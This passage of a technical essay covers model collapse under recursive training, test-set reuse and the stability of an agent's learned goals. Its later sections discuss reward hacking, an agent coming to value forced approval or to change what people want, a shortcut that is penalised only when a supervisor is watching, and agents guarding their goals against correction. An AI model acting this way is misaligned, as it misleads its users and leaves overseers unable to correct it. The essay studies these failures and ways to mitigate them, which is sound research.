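The errors do return when a generative model, one that produces text or pictures, supplies training data for its successor. This loop resembles a teacher and student, except that each new model completely replaces the previous teacher. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats the decline that often follows as a form of forgetting, and applies the same theory to the benefits of replay.

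The decline occurs even with a bell curve that is fitted to a sample of numbers, then repeatedly refitted to a new sample of the same size drawn from the last fitted curve. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the spread shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The standard deviation of a sample is on average slightly smaller than the true one, and these losses compound. With samples of 100, the average standard deviation halves in about 275 generations. With samples of 1,000, it takes about 2,770. A larger sample, like a smaller τ, therefore only delays the decline.

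Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance dropped only slightly. The runs with real text also trained for twice as many passes, so the comparison is not exact.

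Discarding old data matters a great deal. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of handling the data at each generation. One replaces it, and the other accumulates it, so that the original set and all the generated sets stay in the pool. For linear regression the error can be calculated exactly, and the table gives it as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, but on as much data as the accumulated pool would contain.

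| Generations | Replaced, same amount | Replaced, growing amount | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

When datasets accumulate, the i-th makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. However many datasets arrive, these terms add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. The plain average discussed earlier uses the same rates, 1/i.

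The same contrast appeared in neural networks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. Test error rose when they replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. But for a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating data only slowed the rise in error. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

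### Does a fixed set prevent the decline or delay it?

Two early studies reached different conclusions about what a fixed dataset adds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive image generators from scratch, starting from 70,000 photographs of faces. When they kept all the photographs in the training data alongside the generated pictures, quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly. They concluded that fixed real data only delay the decline.

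Adding fresh real data in each generation worked better than reusing a fixed dataset. Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation of a handwritten-digit generator on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 generated ones. The error settled at a level that did not depend on how much data the first model was trained on. A modest amount of generated data could also help, because it carried over information from earlier real data.

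Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that fresh data may be unnecessary. Let r be the number of generated examples for each real one. They prove that retraining is stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and r is small enough. For a type of model that can match the data perfectly, r has to be below ½, and each round then multiplies the error by at most r/(1 − r), which corresponds to κ. With four real examples for each generated one, each round multiplies the error by at most ⅓.

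The proof assumes unlimited samples. With a finite number, the model only stays near the best solution. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments with a diffusion model (a common type of image generator), retraining on 70,000 faces was stable for r below 0.5, while retraining on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 was stable even at r = 1. Training on generated pictures alone made every model diverge.

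The experiments differed in ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous model instead of starting from scratch, and kept r constant. In the face experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues, the pool of generated pictures kept growing, so the share of real ones fell.

They also defined success differently. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigation, where the error levels off above the first model's, from prevention, where later models are at least as good as the first. By this standard, the accumulated regression data only mitigate the decline. The paper found no earlier method that prevented it without outside information, such as fresh data or a verifier that screens the generated examples. It proposes one that uses a model's generated pictures as examples of what to steer away from.

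*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) still listed published arguments on both sides. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the most exact answer so far, for a model that estimates a bell curve from an accumulating pool of data. If the first real sample stays in the pool and all later data are generated, the mean squared error of the estimated average stays between its starting value and twice that value. In an example with 20 real points at the start and 10 generated points added per round, the error rose by 74%. In this setting, a fixed dataset limits the decline rather than just delaying it, but later models never become better than the first.

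With fresh data, Turgeman and Tirer prove, the error goes to zero exactly when the share of the pool contributed by each round's new real data has an infinite sum over all rounds. The same kind of condition determined whether a slow copy loses the influence of its initial weights, but here the influence is that of errors in the first sample. Any constant fraction of real data in each batch satisfies the condition, although progress can be extremely slow. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if only 1% is.

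They also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, and the results mostly matched the theory. Without new real pictures, quality never improved on the first model, but the loss of quality stayed bounded. With some new real pictures in every round, quality was always better than at the start, though it stopped improving when generated pictures made up most of each batch. These experiments were too short to rule out a slow decline later, and the face generator that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested was still getting worse. I expect a fixed set to limit runaway growth in most systems, but the limit may be well above the original error.

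Accumulation also makes every generation train on more data than the last. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a scheme that avoids this growth by drawing a subset of fixed size from the pool. If all the datasets are equally large, only about 1% of that subset is real data by the hundredth generation. Keeping the real data's influence constant requires reserving a constant share of the subset for it. Doing this from the beginning is safer, because recovery after a collapse is nearly impossible, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

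### Testing each update before accepting it

Held-out examples are never used in training, so they do not influence the network's updates. But a program can periodically score the slow copy on them, accept the new version if the score is good enough, and otherwise restore the last accepted version or stop.

If the copy's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score on 1,000 held-out items is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Scoring two versions on the same items makes the comparison more precise. If only one version is right on 2% of the items, and the two agree on the rest, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points. But a true loss of 0.2 points, or two items in 1,000, is still too small to detect.

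Suppose each update lowers true accuracy by 0.2 points, and the program rejects any version that scores more than 2 points below a reference score. If the reference is the previous version, almost every update passes. After 50 updates, true accuracy has fallen 10 points to 80%, though no single test has shown a problem. If the reference is the original version, the expected gap reaches 2 points at the tenth update, and the program will probably reject a version around then. Noise can shift the rejection by several updates, but the losses no longer add up unnoticed.

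Slow updating makes the comparison with the previous version even less useful. If the live network scores 10 points lower than the copy and τ is 0.001, one step lowers the copy's score by only about 0.01 points, or a tenth of an item, but 693 steps lower it by roughly 5 points.

Medical regulators know this problem from drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. Each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before and still pass a test for being "not much worse". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the approval of updates to diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They scored each model on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and allowed an update to lose up to 5 points on one if it improved the other.

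In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Both measures therefore fell by 1.25 points every two updates. A policy that compared each model with the last approved one let both fall well below their starting values.

Comparing new models only with the original can also fail. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that tested only against the original did worst, because once the models were much better than the original, it let them lose those gains. Feng and colleagues' preferred policies require a new model to pass a test against every version approved so far. These policies controlled the creep in the first simulation and kept most of the gains in the second.

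The guarantees for those policies hold only if the tests use new patient data and the population does not change much. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods of this kind control the error rate only if the data distribution stays constant. Changes in the data do not affect a test on a fixed held-out set, but only because the set does not reflect them.

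### How a test set wears out

A fixed set also becomes less trustworthy the more often it is used to choose between versions. Suppose a program produces 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores best on the 1,000 items. If the scores vary independently, the best score will average about 92.4%, although no version is better than any other. If the true accuracy of every version had fallen to 88%, the best score would average about 90.6%, so the chosen version would appear slightly better than the original.

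Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence what someone tests next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout, which gives access to held-out data only through an algorithm that limits how much each answer reveals. Its guarantees hold because the whole exchange has a short description.

Keeping only a short record of test results limits how training can adapt to a held-out set. For example, a test might return only "pass" or "fail", and almost always "pass". There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences of 1,000 results, but only 500,501 have at most two failures. If training receives nothing else from the held-out set, it can adapt to that set in at most that many ways. Publishing exact scores, or using them to choose between many candidates, removes this protection.

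The protection has limits. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the set's size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many. Managing access also cannot make 1,000 items precise enough to detect a loss of 0.2 points. For a system that runs indefinitely, the practical remedy is to add new test items from time to time, though the dataset is then no longer strictly fixed.

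### Where the data have no effect

Labelled examples in the training loss do not become less useful in quite this way, but the network can memorize them. Once it fits every example, the labelled term has no effect on training until the network starts to get one wrong again. Good performance on those examples is then poor evidence of how the network performs on anything else, so they cannot also serve as the test set.

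Suppose one parameter determines the network's answers on inputs like the labelled ones, another determines its answers on all other inputs, and κ₀ is 1.2 for both. Labels with a weight of 1 lower κ to 0.6 for the first parameter and leave it at 1.2 for the second. Errors in the second parameter keep growing while the labelled loss looks perfect, and a held-out test made of similar examples would not reveal them either. In a real network the two kinds of input share parameters, so the labels usually have some influence on the other inputs, but this is not guaranteed.

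A pull of weight 1 towards saved weights would act on both parameters and stop the growth in both. A penalty on departures from the checkpoint's outputs has a similar advantage, because the checkpoint can supply an answer for any input, including unlabelled ones. Those answers may be wrong, while the dataset's labels are usually right but cover few inputs. Using both makes sense if the labels have enough weight to override the checkpoint where the two disagree.

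## Would a slow copy keep an agent's goals in place while its world model learns?

A slow copy would not keep an agent's goals in place by itself. If the part of the agent that scores outcomes is a slow copy of one that keeps learning, it eventually takes on whatever changes that part learns. Freezing the scoring part fixes its weights, but what they score can still change, because they act on features that the world model keeps changing. A slow scoring part tied to a fixed reference can follow the features without following every change of goal, but only in the cases the reference covers. The claim about the slow copy follows from the algebra, while the evidence for the claims about freezing and the fixed reference comes from small or indirect experiments.

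### The parts of the agent

*My AGI Threat Model* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent with three learned parts. A world model predicts what will happen, a value function scores how desirable a predicted outcome is, and a planner looks for actions whose outcomes score well. Programmers write a fourth part, the reward calculator, which might give a reward whenever someone presses a button or the agent solves a math problem. A learning rule adjusts the value function to predict future reward better. Because the planner pursues whatever the value function scores highly, the current value function determines the agent's goals.

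The value function takes as input the world model's latent variables, the internal numbers that represent what the model has learned. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football only because football is a concept in their world model. Nobody can plan to bring about a pattern they have never conceived of. The reward calculator doesn't have this restriction, because its input can come from a button or a camera.

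The world model has to keep learning after deployment, or the agent could not pick up an idea in a conversation and use it later. In 2021 Byrnes argued that the value function must keep learning too. If the agent wants to invent a better microscope and finds that it first needs a smaller laser, the value function has to learn to assign value to the smaller laser.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers limiting updates to an agent's desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, so an agent could in principle keep updating its beliefs without updating its desires. Byrnes thinks such an agent could still be very capable, and that if it needed new desires, programmers could keep them too weak to override the important ones.

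The reason to limit the updates is that reward functions contain mistakes, and the value function fits those mistakes more closely the longer it trains. If human approval is part of the reward, a capable agent could learn to value forcing people to approve. But if the updates stop, the agent has to apply old desires to situations they never covered. Byrnes doesn't resolve this dilemma. He argues from neuroscience and existing reinforcement learning about a kind of agent that nobody has built.

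### A slow scoring part and a frozen one

Suppose the world model describes each situation x by a list of features h(x), and the scoring part gives it the score w · h(x), the sum of the features weighted by w. Suppose also that the features average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The agreement between two scoring rules is the correlation between their scores over many situations. It is 1 if they rank everything alike, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

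In the slow design, a fast scoring part trains on rewards at every step, and the agent acts on a slow copy of it. The earlier proof applies here, so if the fast part's weights change and stay changed, the copy's weights do too. The design therefore protects well against a brief run of wrong rewards, but not at all against a lasting error in the reward function.

A frozen scoring part avoids this, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose the two features are how warm a room is and how bright it is, and the weights are (1, 0), so the agent wants warmth. Further training then rotates the features by an angle φ. The first becomes

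cos φ × warmth + sin φ × brightness,

and the second becomes cos φ × brightness − sin φ × warmth. The world model has lost nothing, because both original quantities are recoverable from the new features. If its later layers adjust, it makes exactly the same predictions, so prediction errors do nothing to discourage the rotation. But the frozen weights still pick out the first feature, and their agreement with the original score is now cos φ.

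| Rotation | Agreement with the original score | Pairs of situations ranked as before |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 83% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 67% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 180° | −1 | 0% |

The last column assumes that situations are spread evenly in all directions. At 90° the agent seeks bright rooms, and at 180° it seeks cold ones, even though its scoring weights have not changed. The early stages of this shift are easy to miss because the agreement is still 0.98 after a rotation of 10°.

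With more than two features, a rotation may also leave the score unchanged if it mixes only features that have no weight in the score. Whether learning systems change in such harmless directions has to be measured, and the best measurements come from mice. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings of hundreds of neurons in mice that ran the same virtual maze for weeks. The animals' behaviour stayed steady while the activity of individual neurons changed. A weighted sum of that activity gave the animal's position, speed and direction of view, but weights fitted on one day became less accurate as days passed.

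The change did less damage than random drift would have, and a single set of weights fitted to all the days still worked fairly well. But to match weights fitted afresh each day, Rule and colleagues had to let the weights change by about 12–25% per session. A simple learning rule could make these adjustments, though it needed the animal's true movements to compute its errors. The parallel is only suggestive, because the weights decoded movement from brain activity and did not represent an artificial agent's goals. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) cites a theory in which noisy learning rotates such representations while preserving their overall structure, as in the example of the rooms.

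If the features keep rotating, a scoring part has to rotate with them to keep scoring the same thing, and a very slow copy falls too far behind. Suppose the features turn by 30° every 1,000 steps, and the fast scoring part adjusts perfectly so that it always scores warmth. A slow copy with τ = 0.01 trails it by 3°, which barely matters. At τ = 0.001 the copy trails by 28° and its agreement with the fast part falls to 0.89. At τ = 0.0001 it trails by 79° and the agreement is 0.19. Lowering the update rate therefore delays changes of goal, but it also makes the copy worse at keeping its current goal as the features rotate.

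Some evidence from language models suggests that a scoring part benefits from following the model it judges. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that uses the internal features of the chat model it scores. After each round of training, they updated only the layers that combine those features and produce the score. On held-out pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the updated reward model picked the answer labelled as better 77.4% of the time with one chat model and 78.6% with another. An ordinary frozen reward model did so 72.3% of the time.

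With the new layers but no updates, the chat models did worse than with the ordinary reward model. Those layers had never learned to use the features, so this result doesn't test drift. The successful version also calls for some caution, because it trained on pairs made from the reward model's own highest and lowest scores, with no new labels from outside. The same kind of uncorrected loop ruined image classifiers in long runs, and these dialogue runs were short, at about 51,000 sampled answers.

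### When the old concepts no longer fit

A rotation is the easy case, since every old feature still exists in the new description. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers cases where some old features no longer exist. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model, and the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan.

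De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old goal to the result. If U is the old scoring rule and m is the translation, the new rule scores a new state x as U(m(x)). When the translation is uncertain, m gives probabilities. A program finds m by searching for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, with the mismatch measured by KL divergence.

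In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best translation in ten attempts matched each old end with the corresponding new one and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still wants the right-hand end, as one would hope.

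The ends are easy to identify because the agent can see when it has reached one. If the original goal had been the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a score of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. Nobody chose that score for the middle, so the translation has partly determined the goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

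Byrnes's examples are closer to what people might want from an AI. An agent told to do what its programmer wants may at first model the programmer as having one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people want contradictory things at different times, and the instruction no longer has a clear meaning. Byrnes compares defining an agent's desires by such concepts to building on "shifting sand". He argues that people can consult their social instincts again when they face a strange new case, but an agent without such instincts might extend the concept almost at random.

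A reader disputes this in a comment on the post, arguing that current language models already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes thinks such cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Neither has a test that would settle the disagreement.

### Telling a new description from a new goal

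Suppose the scoring weights in the rooms example move from (1, 0) to (0.87, −0.5). If the features have turned by 30°, these are exactly the weights that keep the agent wanting warmth, but if they haven't turned, the agent now wants rooms that are warm and dark. The weights move the same distance in both cases, so the drift rate, the total drift and the lag of a slow copy are also the same, and no choice of τ can allow one change while blocking the other.

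A pull towards the saved scoring weights does not distinguish them either. If it is as strong as the pull towards the correct new weights, the scoring part stops halfway between the two, 15° away from a goal it would otherwise have kept exactly. A saved scoring part is a fixed reference for meaning only if someone also saves the world model it was trained with. Together they give every situation its original score, but their scores don't reflect anything the agent has learned about since.

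The other option is to use a fixed set of situations that people have already scored. The current world model processes them, and training pulls the scoring part towards weights that reproduce the original scores. When the features rotate, this pull rotates with them. The table shows how closely each of the three designs agrees with the original score after everything has stopped moving. In the third row, the pull towards these weights is as strong as the pull towards the fast scoring part.

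| Scoring part | Features turn 60° | Fast part's goal turns 60° | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frozen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slow copy tied to scored examples | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The tied copy does best overall, but it still follows half of the change in goal. A stronger pull would reduce that, as would training the fast part on the same examples. The calculation also assumes that the examples vary in both features. If every room in the set were equally bright, we couldn't tell from their scores whether the agent had begun to care about brightness, which is the usual weakness of fixed data.

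People could instead inspect the agent from outside, but they would have to do so repeatedly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model drifts after its evaluation if it learns while serving users. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* adds that a developer who keeps pausing an agent to reanalyse its world model may lose out to one who does not.

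Human judgement is not a perfectly fixed reference either. Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between changing people's goals through good advice and changing them through manipulation. An agent whose goal refers to what people want could therefore meet that goal by changing what they want.

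### Letting the current goals judge each update

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a way to keep updating an agent's values while screening the data used to update them. The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns more of the observed reward but does worse at the intended task. The agent learns a value function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. It first trains on examples that contain no hacking.

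After that, the program checks each new example whose reward differs noticeably from the prediction:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, 5,000 in a typical grid task, with the new example included for only one of them.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting points and adds up the rewards that the current reward model predicts, plus the value function's estimate for the final situation. The evaluator stays frozen during this comparison.
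3. It admits the example if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the example and restarts the task.

The evaluator then keeps learning from the admitted examples, so it is neither frozen nor tied to its starting point over a whole run.

The experiments covered four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In one grid world, Box Moving, the agent earns 1 point for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. A faulty cell gives 5 points, but exploiting it repeatedly moves the box down. One robot arm could earn 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps, whatever its real target was. Ordinary learners exploited faults of this kind. With the screening, agents did about as well on the true objective in all seven tasks as an agent trained on the correct reward.

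The ordinary learners also kept slow copies of their value networks (τ = 0.005) but still learned to hack. This is expected because the faulty rewards entered their training targets directly, and the copies served only to stabilize learning.

In one variant, Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single training step, instead of training two copies for longer. This did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the value function and the reward model already gave the new behaviour high scores. Checking a slow copy only against its previous version, as discussed earlier, fails for a similar reason.

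A permanently frozen reward model did better than one might expect. With no screening at all, an agent that learned from it matched the correctly rewarded agent in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present but is always wrong by the intended standard. Nine of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the correctly rewarded agent. (It also failed in Tomato Watering, but there the screening method had the advantage of a world model that tracked the true state, so the comparison is unfair.)

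This success does not answer the objection about changing features, because the frozen reward model took the environment's own description of each state as its input. The researchers came closer to that problem when they increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, a purely visual change. Predicted rewards became inaccurate, and the screening caught harmful examples less consistently.

The method also comes with a proof that if the evaluator's estimate of a policy's true return is never wrong by more than ε, admitting an example can lower that return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The bound applies to each example separately, so many small losses could still add up. It can also be loose. With the settings used in most of the grid worlds, an error of 0.05 in each predicted reward allows a loss of about 1.6, though no single reward exceeds 1. Opryshko and colleagues expect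 the actual loss to be smaller, because the two copies share most of the evaluator's errors.

The screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In the grid worlds, the first examples came from versions of the task with the fault removed, and without training on them the method did no better than an ordinary learner. Nearly all the comparisons used the true environment to predict what each policy would do, although a learned model worked in Box Moving.

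Screening examples by current values also protects any faults in those values. If the reward model has already learned to value a flawed shortcut, the program admits examples that teach the agent to exploit that shortcut. Byrnes expects capable agents to guard their goals in a similar way without any such program, much as a person might refuse to try cigarettes to avoid becoming addicted. That helps if the agent's goals are good but prevents anyone from correcting bad ones.
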